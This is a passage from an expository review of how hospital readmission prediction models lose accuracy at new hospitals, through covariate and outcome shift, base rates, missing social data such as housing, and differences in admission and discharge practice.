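The part in round brackets is the effect of covariate shift. It compares two groups of patients, with the error rate for each kind of patient fixed at its source value. The last part is the effect of outcome shift, where the patients are the target hospital's and only their error rates change.

An invented example with two strata, or kinds of patient, shows how this works.

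| Patients | Share at source | Share at target | Error rate at source | Error rate at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few emergency visits | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Many emergency visits | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The error rate at the source hospital is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.124. At the target hospital it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.220, an increase of 0.096. The hypothetical error rate, which combines the target's shares with the source's error rates, is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.168. Covariate shift accounts for 0.168 − 0.124 = 0.044 of the increase, and outcome shift accounts for the other 0.220 − 0.168 = 0.052.

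These amounts depend on the order of the steps. Singh and colleagues change the patients first and the error rates afterwards. If the error rates changed first, the hypothetical figure would be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.160. Outcome shift would then contribute 0.036 and covariate shift 0.060, so covariate shift would look like the bigger problem, though the total would still be 0.096. The two orders give different amounts because the error rate rose most among patients with many visits, who also became more common. Either order is legitimate, so a claim that a loss is "mostly" covariate shift may depend on which one was used.

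Researchers cannot observe the hypothetical error rate, so they have to estimate it from patients at the academic hospital who resemble those at the safety-net hospital. If the safety-net hospital treats a kind of patient that the academic hospital never sees, the data contain no basis for an estimate.

### Searching for the patients with the largest losses

The same formula works within a subgroup of patients if every average covers only that subgroup. Covariate shift can also occur within a subgroup. In the invented example, suppose half of the source's patients with many visits have three to five visits and an error rate of 0.20, and the other half have six or more visits and an error rate of 0.40, which averages to the 0.30 in the table. If three quarters of the target's patients with many visits have six or more, the same error rates average to 0.35. The subgroup's error rate rises by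 0.05 because more of its patients have six or more visits, even though the model does no worse on either group.

Singh and colleagues set two thresholds before they searched the readmission data. A subgroup had to contain at least 5% of the records at each hospital, or about 370 at the academic hospital and 330 at the safety-net hospital. The model's accuracy in that subgroup also had to fall by more than 2 percentage points because of one kind of shift. Without such limits, the tests would flag groups and losses too small to matter.

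There are far too many possible subgroups to check one at a time. The researchers therefore use half of the records to choose a promising subgroup and the other half to test it:

1. For the covariate test, they drop inputs that have no correlation with the model's errors, which left 20 of the 27. An irrelevant input can otherwise seem to cause a loss merely because it helped to define the subgroup.
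2. On the first half of the records, they fit models that estimate Z₀ and Z₁ for each patient. They also estimate how much more common each kind of patient is at the target than at the source, much as Ren and colleagues did to calculate their weights.
3. They choose a candidate subgroup for each kind of shift. For outcome shift, it contains every patient whose estimated error rate is more than 2 points higher at the target. For covariate shift, they search for a combination of error-prone patients who are more common at the target and easy patients who are less common there. Both push up the subgroup's error rate.
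4. On the second half of the records, they calculate the candidate's loss, correct it for mistakes in the fitted models, and test whether it exceeds 2 points.

A significant result is evidence that at least one sufficiently large subgroup has lost more than 2 points through the kind of shift being tested. Both tests gave significant results for the readmission model. The covariate test identified the subgroup with the 15.4-point loss.

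It is less certain which patients belong in such a subgroup. In simulations where the researchers knew the true subgroup, the covariate test detected a shift in 94% of the datasets but recovered the subgroup with an accuracy of only 41.9%. The outcome test detected a shift in 56% and recovered the subgroup with an accuracy of 73.7%.

After a significant result, the researchers look for the inputs responsible. They sorted the readmission inputs into four categories: emergency visits, demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. For covariate shift, they calculate the loss if only one category had changed and the other inputs still depended on it as they did at the academic hospital. For outcome shift, they assume that a patient's risk at the safety-net hospital depends only on the risk the same patient would have had at the academic hospital and on the inputs in that category. A category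 is a possible explanation if it leaves no more than 2 points of the loss unexplained.

A category stays on the list of suspected categories unless the data rule it out, so a p-value above 0.05 keeps it there. With little data, the tests can rule out very few categories, and the list gets long. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that a category is responsible, and someone has to investigate.

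Singh and colleagues have released the method as free software that runs in under ten minutes on about 10,000 records. It doesn't need access to a model's internal workings, but it does need the model's outputs, along with inputs and outcomes for patients at both hospitals. A safety-net hospital that buys a model from a vendor may be unable to get records from the hospitals where the vendor trained it.

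### The count of emergency visits

The number of emergency visits was the most likely source of both covariate shift and outcome shift. According to Singh and colleagues, this pattern can mean that the two hospitals define an input differently. They checked how each hospital's data reached the model and found that the count was indeed extracted from the records differently at each hospital.

They don't describe the difference, but an invented example shows why it would look like both kinds of shift. Suppose the academic hospital counts emergency visits in the past six months and the safety-net hospital counts them over the past two years. High counts will be more common at the safety-net hospital, which looks like covariate shift. A count of four at the academic hospital describes a patient who has needed emergency care four times in six months, while at the safety-net hospital it may describe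 somebody who comes in twice a year and has a lower risk of readmission. Patients with identical recorded inputs then have different readmission rates, which looks like outcome shift. Both apparent shifts could occur even if the patients and their care were the same at both hospitals.

After the researchers corrected the count and repeated the covariate test, the result was no longer significant. This is fairly good evidence that the error caused much of the apparent covariate shift, especially since they found the error by checking the data rather than inferring it from a p-value. The new result doesn't show that the covariate loss disappeared, because a loss of up to 2 points would not count and the test can miss larger ones.

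Singh and colleagues report nothing else about the corrected data. They don't give the average accuracy, the accuracy in the affected subgroup or the outcome test, so the outcome shift may have shrunk, stayed the same or disappeared. They also don't say whether they retrained the model, which they would have needed to do if they changed the academic hospital's count.

In their appendix, they offer another explanation for the large loss among patients with many emergency visits. They write that safety-net patients go to emergency departments for very different reasons. That is plausible, since a person without a regular doctor may go there for a problem that somebody else would take to a clinic. The same number of visits would then carry a different risk even if both hospitals counted them identically. This is an outcome shift, so the missing outcome test is the relevant one. Of the two explanations,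 only the extraction error has direct evidence so far.

A hospital can fix a badly extracted input by rewriting a database query, but if its patients' risks really are different, it has to correct the model's predicted risks.

### How much accuracy a useless rule would lose

The difference between the two hospitals' readmission rates could also explain the average loss of 6.1 points. A rule that never flags anyone is wrong only about patients who are readmitted, so its accuracy is 87.6% at the academic hospital and 81.5% at the safety-net hospital. Its accuracy falls by the same 6.1 points as the model's, even though the rule uses no inputs and has no predictive ability to lose.

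The match could be a coincidence, so it doesn't prove that the model flagged nobody. The method doesn't automatically produce such a match. In the paper's other main example, a model predicts which people have public health insurance. The share with this coverage rose from 19.9% in Nebraska to 40.4% in Louisiana, so a rule that predicted "no" for everyone would have lost 20.5 points. The model lost 13.7.

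Still, the possibility is realistic. Calculating accuracy requires a cut-off that turns each predicted risk into a yes or no, and Singh and colleagues don't report theirs. Classification software commonly uses 50% by default. When only 12.4% of patients are readmitted, few have a predicted risk that high, so a model with that cut-off might flag almost nobody.

A short formula shows how much of the loss the base rate could explain in general. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity, and c the specificity, which is the share of patients who don't return whom the model leaves unflagged. Then:

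accuracy = π × s + (1 − π) × c

If sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) are the same at both hospitals, the change in accuracy is the change in the readmission rate (π) multiplied by (s − c). The readmission rate is 0.061 higher at the safety-net hospital. The rule that flags nobody has s = 0 and c = 1, so it loses the full 6.1 points. A model with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90% would lose 3.7 points. If the real model had those values at the academic hospital, the other 2.4 points would have to come from worse sensitivity or specificity at the safety-net hospital.

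The choice of cut-off can even reverse the direction of the change. The table uses the same two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 discharges, and readmission rates of 15% at the source and 22.5% at the target.

| Rule | Accuracy at source | Accuracy at target | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag predicted risks of 20% or more | 65.0% | 67.5% | +2.5 |
| Flag predicted risks of 40% or more | 83.0% | 79.5% | −3.5 |
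| Flag nobody | 85.0% | 77.5% | −7.5 |

The first two rows describe the same model and patients. A hospital that looked only at the first row would conclude that the model had improved, although all its predicted risks were too low. At the source hospital, the useless rule has the highest accuracy of the three.

Base rates also complicate the search for subgroups. If a rule flags nobody, every readmission is an error, so Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) are the readmission risks of patients with inputs x. The tests would then find groups whose readmission rates differ between the hospitals, which could be useful to know but wouldn't measure how well the model predicts. Correcting the emergency count would also leave the average accuracy unchanged if the model still flagged nobody, because the same patients would be readmitted. Reporting the accuracy after the correction would have shown whether this happened.

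AUC and calibration would be more informative, but Singh and colleagues report neither for the readmission model. They do report AUCs for the insurance model. They also don't compare the transferred model with one trained at the safety-net hospital. The type of model is also unclear, because the main text describes gradient boosting and the appendix describes a random forest. The two can produce quite different predicted risks from the same data, so another team couldn't reproduce the model from the paper's description alone.

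The analysis relies on accuracy because the formula needs a loss for each patient, and AUC compares patients in pairs. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) left an extension to AUC for later in the forerunner of this work, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. The formula would already work with the squared difference between a patient's predicted risk and the outcome, which needs no cut-off and responds to miscalibration. That measure also tends to get worse as readmissions rise from 12.4% to 18.5%, so a comparison with a locally trained model would still be necessary.

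### An earlier comparison inside one hospital

Feng and colleagues took a model trained on the general patients of a large safety-net hospital and applied it to the same hospital's heart failure patients, with 3,750 records for each group. The inputs were four demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mostly because of covariate shift.

That model could have been flagging nobody only if 47% of the heart failure patients were readmitted. It must have either wrongly flagged a very large number of patients or made many errors of both kinds, wrongly flagging some patients and missing others who were readmitted. Its 17-point loss is nearly three times the average loss in the move between hospitals. The comparison is loose because the two models had different inputs and perhaps different cut-offs, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume a model is safe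 for every patient group just because the hospital trained it on its own records.

The 2024 method estimates how much each input contributes to a loss, whereas the 2025 method replaces these estimates with yes-or-no tests that need less data. Comparing averages gave the researchers little idea where to look, because nearly every input differed significantly between general and heart failure patients. Their method identified two groups of diagnoses, both related to drugs or to past mental health and substance use disorders. They had too little data to tell which of the two mattered more.

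The most likely source of a shift can still have several explanations. Feng and colleagues say covariate shift can come from differences in how common a condition is, how often its record is missing, and which patients enter the data. They say outcome shift can come from measurement errors, different definitions of the outcome, and important predictors that the model lacks. Only some of these are differences between patients, so a hospital has to examine its records before drawing conclusions about its patients.

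The published version of the earlier paper, by Singh, Xia and colleagues under the same title, identifies the hospital as Zuckerberg San Francisco General. The 2025 paper doesn't name its hospitals, but most of its researchers work at the University of California, San Francisco, and they thank the doctor who supplied the earlier paper's data. The safety-net hospital is probably the same one, in which case the model moved from one academic hospital to another. A county hospital with no trainees and a small data team could have different problems, and might have nobody with time to discover that its emergency visits had been counted incorrectly.

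## Differences between patients that the model does not see

Even if two hospitals extract every input in the same way, two patients with identical records can have different risks of readmission. For example, a model with no input for housing gives the same score to a patient who lives in an apartment, where she can weigh herself every morning and store her tablets, and a patient who sleeps in a car. Safety-net hospitals usually treat more patients with social risk factors, such as unstable housing, poverty and substance use, and this difference can produce an outcome shift.

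### How a missing input becomes an outcome shift

Consider a group of patients who all have the same recorded inputs, x. Some have housing and some don't, but the record doesn't show which. The group's risk is an average:

P(readmission | x) = (1 − q) × P(readmission | x, housed) + q × P(readmission | x, unhoused)

Here P(readmission | x) is the probability of readmission for a patient with inputs x, and q is the share of patients with those inputs who are unhoused. A model trained without housing data can estimate only the average risk across housed and unhoused patients with the same inputs.

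Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded data, the readmission risk is 10% for housed patients and 25% for unhoused patients at both hospitals. If 2% of these patients are unhoused at the academic hospital, their average risk is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 25% = 10.3%. If 28% are unhoused at the safety-net hospital, it is 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 25% = 14.2%. The academic hospital's model does not see housing status, so it predicts 10.3% at both hospitals. This is 3.9 percentage points too low at the safety-net hospital, even though each group's risk is the same at both.

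If housing were one of the model's inputs, the same difference between the hospitals would be a covariate shift, and the predictions would still be right. So whether a difference is a covariate shift or an outcome shift depends partly on what the hospitals record.

The error equals the difference in the unhoused share (0.26) multiplied by the difference in risk (15 points), so it disappears if either is zero. Other inputs can also reduce it. For example, if unhoused patients go to emergency departments more often, a model that counts those visits already predicts a higher risk for many of them.

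| Per 1,000 patients with identical inputs | Academic hospital | Safety-net hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Housed patients (readmissions) | 980 (98) | 720 (72) |
| Unhoused patients (readmissions) | 20 (5) | 280 (70) |
| Average risk | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| AUC from ranking them by housing | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Without housing data, the AUC within this group is 0.5 at both hospitals, because everyone has the same score. Adding housing data barely helps at the academic hospital, where unhoused patients account for 5 of 103 readmissions, so a developer there could reasonably drop it. At the safety-net hospital, unhoused patients account for 70 of 142 readmissions. Raising every prediction there to 14.2% would correct the average, but the predictions would still be too high for housed patients and much too low for unhoused ones.

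### Housing and drug use in San Francisco

The 28% in the example comes from an urban safety-net hospital in San Francisco. Steverson, Marano and colleagues (2023), in *Predictors of All-Cause 30-Day Readmissions in Patients with Heart Failure*, studied 290 patients treated there for heart failure between October 2018 and April 2019. Two doctors read each patient's chart and classified housing by where the patient went at discharge. The patients' mean age was 59, and only 40% had Medicare.

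The researchers estimated relative risks with a regression that adjusted each factor for the others and for age, sex, race and type of heart failure. A relative risk of 2 means twice as many readmissions as in the comparison group.

| Factor | Patients | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 48 | 2.06 (1.19–3.54) |
| Living in a shelter | 9 | 3.16 (1.26–7.93) |
| In temporary housing | 24 | 1.01 (0.43–2.35) |
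| Intravenous drug use | 29 | 2.34 (1.36–4.01) |
| Mental illness | 56 | 1.15 (0.66–2.01) |
| Diabetes | 105 | 1.30 (0.82–2.05) |
| High blood pressure | 217 | 1.15 (0.67–1.95) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 149 | 1.14 (0.73–1.79) |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 98 | 0.86 (0.53–1.39) |
| Coronary artery disease | 136 | 0.82 (0.52–1.29) |

The shelter estimate is based on nine people, five of whom returned. The paper's abstract gives a slightly different figure for intravenous drug use, 2.00 (1.08–3.70). Alcohol and methamphetamine use were also more common among patients who returned, but the final regression leaves them out, so their separate effects are unknown.

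The paper gives both 74 and 88 as the number of patients readmitted. Its table shows 74 patients and 88 readmissions, since 61 patients returned once, 12 twice and one three times. The reported rate of 25.5% is 74 out of 290. The regression counts readmissions, so the relative risks partly reflect the 13 patients who came back more than once.

Before adjustment, 44% of patients who were homeless or in a shelter were readmitted, compared with 21% of housed patients. If all patients had been readmitted at the housed patients' rate, the hospital's overall rate would have been about 5 percentage points lower. Housing the homeless patients might not lower it by that much, because they may differ from housed patients in other ways, including drug use.

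These relative risks can't go straight into the formula above either. The formula requires the difference in risk between patients with identical inputs, but the regression didn't adjust for earlier admissions or emergency visits, which most readmission models use as inputs. The 28% also includes the patients in temporary housing, whose risk was apparently no higher than that of housed patients. Without them, the share is 20%, and the average risk in the example falls from 14.2% to about 13%.

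None of the medical comorbidities had a statistically significant association with readmission. Steverson and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, but 290 patients are too few to show that comorbidities don't matter. The confidence interval for diabetes ranges from an 18% lower risk to double the risk, and the estimate would have needed to be about 1.6 times the risk to be significant. The yes-or-no variable for kidney disease also groups mild cases with patients on dialysis. The results show that housing and drug use probably matter a good deal in these patients, but they provide little evidence about whether illness matters less.

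Studies elsewhere give mixed support. *Social Determinants of Health and 30-Day Readmission for Heart Failure Patients*, which used diagnosis codes from US hospitals, found 60% higher odds of readmission among homeless patients. *Examining the association of social risk with heart failure readmission* reviewed the charts of 1,500 veterans aged 65 or over. Marginal housing was rare, affecting under 1% of those who were readmitted and 3% of those who were not, and substance abuse was no more common among those readmitted. The veterans were older than the San Francisco patients and had access to their own national health system, so both results may be right.

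The share of homeless patients also varies between cities, so a hospital has to measure its own. Homeless patients accounted for 11.2% of stays at two urban hospitals in Hawaii (LaWall, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Living Alone and Homelessness as Predictors of 30-Day Potentially Preventable Hospital Readmission*).

### Adding social data to the model

The obvious fix is to add the missing inputs. Researchers at one urban safety-net health system tried this with 16,540 adults admitted between July 2016 and June 2018. They considered mental health diagnoses, access to housing and the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighborhoods by measures such as income and education. They named their new version of LACE "LACE-SDH", for "social determinants of health".

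In a validation sample of 8,314 patients, LACE-SDH, which adds social factors to LACE, had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for LACE and 0.61 for LACE+. Epic's model did best, at 0.71. LACE-SDH's gain over LACE is small, and some of it may come from fitting the model to local patients. The factors most strongly associated with readmission, none of which directly measures housing or income, were leaving hospital against medical advice (odds ratio 3.19), a mental health diagnosis (2.06) and earlier use of health care (1.94).

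The study is also one of the few to test existing models directly in safety-net patients. Epic's AUC was close to the one at Zuckerberg San Francisco General. LACE+ did far worse than it had in Ontario or Lucerne, so a model that ranks patients fairly well in two places can still do poorly at a safety-net system.

A larger study in Dallas and Fort Worth included a university-affiliated safety-net hospital among its six sites. In *Predicting all-cause readmissions using electronic health record data from the entire hospitalization*, Nguyen, Makam and colleagues (2016) used data from half of 32,922 patients to build a model with 24 inputs, and tested it on the other half. They tracked readmissions to 75 hospitals in the region. The model's AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for LACE, HOSPITAL and an earlier model that used only data from the first day.

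Medicaid coverage was associated with 55% higher odds of readmission after adjustment for the model's other inputs. Adding poverty, unemployment, income and education in the patient's ZIP code did not improve its predictions. In the half of the sample used to build the model, 22% of Medicaid patients were readmitted, compared with 10% of patients in a category that combined charity care, self-payment and other coverage. Both groups probably included many poor people. Texas gave Medicaid to few adults who were not disabled, pregnant or raising children, so the Medicaid input may have reflected disability as much as poverty.

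Nguyen and colleagues conclude that better predictions will probably require psychosocial and behavioral information that health records lack. This is plausible, but their study can't confirm it, because a modest AUC could also mean that many readmissions depend on chance events after discharge. They also excluded patients who left against medical advice, the group with the highest odds of readmission in the LACE-SDH study. They split the patients at random, so the training data included patients from the safety-net hospital, and they don't report the model's AUC for that hospital separately.

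Saleh, Makam and colleagues (2020) used the same data in *Can we predict early 7-day readmissions* to study returns within seven days, which the model predicted with an AUC of 0.66. When they refitted the model to these returns, the odds ratio for Medicaid fell from 1.55 to 1.37, while the one for low sodium at discharge rose from 1.34 to 1.49. Social circumstances may therefore matter more after the first week, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

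### Reading social needs from clinical notes

Hospital records often lack a reliable field for housing. Diagnosis codes exist for social problems, but staff seldom use them. *Change in address in electronic health records* cites a study in which 2.03% of patients had such a code recorded. Doctors, nurses and social workers may mention social problems in their notes, so researchers have used software to extract this information.

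Ricket, Matheny and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors to improve prediction*, tested whether adding social risk factors from patients' notes improves a readmission model. They searched 93,670 notes on 6,165 heart attack patients at Vanderbilt for seven factors, including living alone, depression and trouble taking medication as prescribed. Adding these factors to the HOSPITAL score raised its AUC from 0.635 to 0.669. But when they gave the regression the score's components as separate inputs, adding the factors brought no significant improvement. They cite three earlier studies that also found no significant improvement.

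Even the first gain is doubtful, because the notes included some written up to 30 days after discharge. A few of these may come from the readmission itself, and no hospital would have them when it calculates a score. The seven factors also left out housing and money.

Language models can't extract information that clinicians never recorded, even though newer ones interpret notes more flexibly. *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* (Shao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to analyze the discharge notes of 2,065 intensive care patients. The model extracted a housing status from only 0.02% of notes, but its accuracy on housing was 87% because "unspecified" was nearly always the right answer. The researchers report that limited transportation doubled the odds of readmission, but the confidence interval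 runs from 0.88 to 4.87 and the model found transportation in only 0.08% of notes. They didn't test whether any of the factors improved predictions.

Asking patients directly reveals many housing problems that a search of their notes misses. Vest, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, surveyed 1,252 primary care patients in Indianapolis, 43% of whom had unstable housing. Of the patients with unstable housing, a keyword-based program found 6% from a year of notes, while the short screening questions in Epic's software found 62%. When the program found a housing problem, it was right 86% of the time.

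A more advanced extractor, tested in Florida, did no better. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared its output with a confidential survey of 414 patients. The extractor found none of the 22 who reported unstable housing, although its F1 score had been above 0.90 on notes annotated by experts. The cause may be the extractor, the notes or the survey's definition of unstable housing. Epic's questionnaire identified only 3 of the same 22, so patients' answers also depended on who asked and how.

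*Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* (Pita, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) used a better reference, Washington, DC's records of people who used homeless services. Reviewers read one hospital's notes and codes for 332 admissions of these people and found no mention of homelessness in 39% of the admissions.

Suppose both hospitals in the earlier example identify 60% of their unhoused patients, roughly the rate for admissions in Washington. Some patients with no housing problem on record would then be unhoused, so the average risk in this group would be 10.1% at the academic hospital and 12.0% at the safety-net hospital. The model's error for these patients would shrink from 3.9 percentage points to 1.9. If the hospitals identified only 6%, as the Indianapolis program did, the error would still be 3.7 points.

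Extraction may work better when social workers help design it. Kothari, Vossler and colleagues (2025), in *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, built a tool for 23 social workers at a safety-net hospital who spent a combined total of over 300 hours a week reading charts. A single note could mention several social problems, often in local abbreviations, and generic definitions of need left out information staff needed for a safe discharge. The team replaced a free-form summary with 15 separate items, defined each one precisely, and attached quotations from the notes so that staff could check each item. The first prototype was highly accurate by the team's measures.

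Lucas Zier, a cardiologist who worked on that tool, has since described what is probably its successor. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg San Francisco General uses generative AI to look for 22 kinds of social need, and that social workers review the results before any recommendation reaches a patient. This process may help patients whether or not it improves a readmission score.

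An extractor that turns clinical notes into model inputs can also lose accuracy at a new hospital. Gabriel (2025) points out in *Reply to Wang* that clinicians write differently in different health systems. A hospital that imports a readmission model with note-based inputs therefore needs to validate both the extractor and the readmission model.

### Neighborhood and race as substitutes

Neighborhood data are cheap and available for nearly everyone with an address. Collecting them doesn't require asking patients embarrassing questions, and they can capture things a patient's chart won't, such as a lack of nearby clinics. But they describe the people who live around a patient, whose circumstances may differ from the patient's own. In a ZIP code where 20% of people are poor, most patients are not, and a homeless patient's address may be a shelter or a relative's house. Steverson and colleagues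 argue for replacing such proxies with facts about each patient.

The evidence favors the critics. ZIP code measures failed in Dallas, and census tract measures did no better in Chicago. *Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions* (Obuobi, Chua and colleagues, 2021) combined the HOSPITAL score with tract data for 37,105 Chicago admissions. The AUC was 0.74 without the social data and 0.71 with them. An extra input shouldn't make a properly fitted regression that much worse on the same patients, so the figures may come from different samples, but there is no sign of a benefit. In Indianapolis, Vest and colleagues trained a model on health records and neighborhood data to identify unstable housing. Of the patients it flagged, 57% had the problem, compared with 43% of all patients, so the model is too weak to use for deciding who needs help with housing.

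In San Francisco, Black patients had 2.27 times as many readmissions as White patients (1.00–5.16) and Hispanic patients had 2.50 times as many (1.05–5.92), even after adjustment for housing and intravenous drug use. If race is a proxy for risks missing from the record, a model without race will underestimate these patients' risk, and fewer of them will get a phone call. Steverson and colleagues included race partly to adjust for factors they hadn't measured, but they warn that using it in risk prediction perpetuates structural racism and can discourage research into the underlying causes.

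Adding race can also introduce a new outcome shift while reducing an old one. If race predicts readmission because it is correlated with, say, unstable housing or poor access to a clinic, its weight depends on how strong those correlations are at the source hospital, and they may be quite different at the target. The San Francisco estimates are weak evidence for any particular weight, since only 7 of the 48 White patients returned.

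The Dallas model did not include race among its 24 inputs. A hospital can also leave race out of its model and still use it to check whether the model is less accurate for some groups. If it is, recording missing circumstances such as housand transportation problems is a better first remedy than adding race, because staff can help patients with those problems.

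## Differences in care and in what the record captures

Two hospitals could treat the same people and still produce different data about them. A patient with heart failure might stay four days at one hospital but only two at the other because it needs the bed. Finding her a nursing home place might take an afternoon at one and ten days at the other. These differences change a readmission model's inputs, and gaps in a hospital's records change the outcome the model learns to predict.

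Length of stay, the L in LACE, is an example. LACE gives 1 point for a stay of one day, 2 for two days, 3 for three, 4 for four to six, 5 for seven to 13, and 7 for 14 or more. Consider a patient with heart failure and uncomplicated diabetes who is admitted as an emergency, has made no recent emergency visits and needs four days of treatment. She scores 6 points on the other three components.

| What the hospital does | Days in hospital | LACE total |
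|---|---|---|
| Treats her for four days and sends her home | 4 | 10 |
| Sends her home early because it needs the bed | 2 | 8 |
| Treats her for four days, then waits ten more for a nursing home place | 14 | 13 |

With the usual cut-off of 10, the hospital that sends her home early doesn't flag her, although leaving early may have raised her risk. The ten days of waiting add 3 points although she is no sicker. The wait may mean that she is frail or has nobody at home, which would matter, but neither is the same as being ill enough to need two weeks of treatment.

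### Who gets a bed

Admission policy affects which patients are in the data. One hospital may admit a man with mild heart failure overnight, while another treats him in the emergency department and sends him home. A one-day stay is therefore often a precaution at the first hospital, but at the second it is more likely to mean that a seriously ill patient left early.

A strict admission policy can create an association between two diseases that are unrelated in the general population. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with heart failure and severe asthma, either of which can put someone in hospital. At a specialized hospital that admits only very ill people, a patient without asthma must usually have had some other serious reason for admission, such as severe heart failure. Asthma therefore appears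 to protect patients from a heart failure readmission.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people come to each of three emergency departments. In each group, 10% have severe heart failure and 10% have severe asthma, independently, so 10 people have both, 90 have only heart failure, 90 have only asthma and 810 have neither. All three hospitals admit everyone with either disease, but they admit different shares of the other 810. The risk of readmission is 30% with severe heart failure and 10% without it, and asthma does not change the risk.

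| Share of the 810 admitted | Severe heart failure, patients without asthma | Severe heart failure, patients with asthma | Readmission risk without asthma | Readmission risk with asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 10% | 21% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

Suppose a model has asthma as an input but not the severity of heart failure. If it were trained at the strictest hospital, it would give patients without asthma a risk of 21%. Their risk is 12% at the hospital that admits everyone, so the model would overestimate the risk of nine in ten patients there. The association weakens as hospitals admit more freely, and in this example it disappears only when the hospital admits everyone.

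Butler and colleagues suggest either dropping asthma from the model or weighting each training patient by 1 / P(admission | asthma, heart failure). The weights make the training patients resemble the general population, but calculating them requires data on people the hospital did not admit, which an inpatient database lacks but emergency department records might include.

Calculating the weights requires knowing how severe each patient's heart failure is, and a hospital that records severity well enough to do this could add it to the model instead. In the example, that would make asthma irrelevant, and the risks of 30% and 10% would hold at all three hospitals. The target hospital also selects which patients it admits. If it admits half of the 810, the risk for patients without asthma is 14%, but a model weighted to match the general population would predict 12%. The weights should therefore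 take account of both hospitals' admission policies.

Differences in prescribing can cause a similar problem. In another of their constructed examples, one clinic prescribes the dementia drug donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, while another prescribes it at the first signs. At the second clinic, a model trained at the first would wrongly treat a donepezil prescription as a sign of imminent severe dementia. Some readmission models count a patient's medications, so they could make the same mistake if doctors at the target hospital prescribe more freely.

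### What a long stay means

In Massachusetts, hospital stays followed by a readmission averaged 7.1 days, 1.8 days longer than other stays, according to *Hospital-Wide Adult All-Payer Readmissions In Massachusetts* (2024), a report from CHIA, the state's health data agency. In the six-hospital study from Dallas and Fort Worth, Saleh and colleagues report 6% higher odds of readmission for each extra day in the hospital, after adjusting for the model's other inputs.

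Longer stays can also be associated with fewer readmissions. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* covers 62,106 stays at a large referral hospital, apparently in China. The median stay was three days for patients who were readmitted and four for those who were not. Surgery probably explains this, since 65% of the patients who were not readmitted had had an operation, compared with 28% of those who were. Patients can spend a week in hospital recovering from a planned operation and not need to return. These figures are unadjusted, but LACE's points for length of stay would probably be of little use there. The direction of the association also differed between two of the Boston hospitals that Ren and colleagues studied.

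Discharge destination is another input that depends on local care. CHIA reports that 12.2% of patients discharged home without services were readmitted, compared with 19.0% of those who had home health care, 17.9% of those sent to rehabilitation and 20.9% of those sent to a nursing facility. Nursing facilities take frailer patients, so their higher rate doesn't show that they cause readmissions.

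*Developing a Real-Time Prediction Model for Medicine Service 30-Day Readmissions* (Trautwein, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in 7,972 patients at Tufts Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. After adjustment for illness and earlier hospital use, patients sent to a nursing facility had 53% higher odds of readmission than patients sent home without services, and patients sent home with services had 64% higher odds.

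Safety-net hospitals may struggle to find nursing facilities for patients who have no insurance or who use drugs. These patients may then go home without help, or to a shelter or the street. The Tufts model would classify them as "home without services" or "other", and only 9% of patients in each of those groups were readmitted. At the San Francisco safety-net hospital, 44% of heart failure patients who were homeless or in a shelter were readmitted. The model could therefore assign its lowest risk to some of the patients most likely to be readmitted.

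The wait for a clinic visit affects both the length of a hospital stay and the risk of readmission after it. A two-day stay may be safe if a clinic checks the patient's weight and medication on the third day after discharge, but much less safe if the first appointment is six weeks away, so the doctor may keep the patient longer. CHIA reports that 36% of readmissions happen within a week of discharge, and the share calculated from the Dallas figures is about 35%, so an appointment two weeks after discharge is too late for over a third of the patients who return.

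Length of stay is also unknown until the patient leaves, and staff at Tufts used LACE inconsistently for this reason. Trautwein and colleagues replaced LACE with a model that had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for LACE. The new model's AUC was 0.66 on later patients. They write that the hospital routinely records the model's inputs at admission, but these include intensive care during the stay and the place of discharge, so staff calculating a score on the first day would have to omit or estimate them.

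### Discharge policy and the shape of the model

Patients who stay longer return more often, but a longer stay may make any given patient less likely to return. Both can be true because sicker patients stay longer and benefit from the extra treatment. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) examines what a hospital can learn from its own discharges about the benefit of an extra day. In its mathematical model, patients arrive at random, their readmission risk falls with each day of care, and crowding carries a penalty. The hospital finds out whether a patient returns after her stay, but not whether she would have returned if she had left a day earlier or later.

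If a hospital discharges everyone whose predicted risk is below a fixed threshold, similar patients leave after a similar number of days, and the hospital gets no data on how they would do after other lengths of stay. Retraining the model on those discharges may therefore not correct wrong predictions.

Liu and colleagues compare this with a policy that sets a target number of patients to keep in the hospital. Each day, the hospital discharges patients until it reaches the target, starting with those who would gain least from staying. Patients stay longer in quiet periods and leave sooner after a rush of arrivals. Under a few assumptions, including random arrivals, Liu and colleagues prove that every type of patient will sometimes leave after every possible length of stay. If the number of arrivals never changes, some lengths of stay may never occur, and the model's errors can persist.

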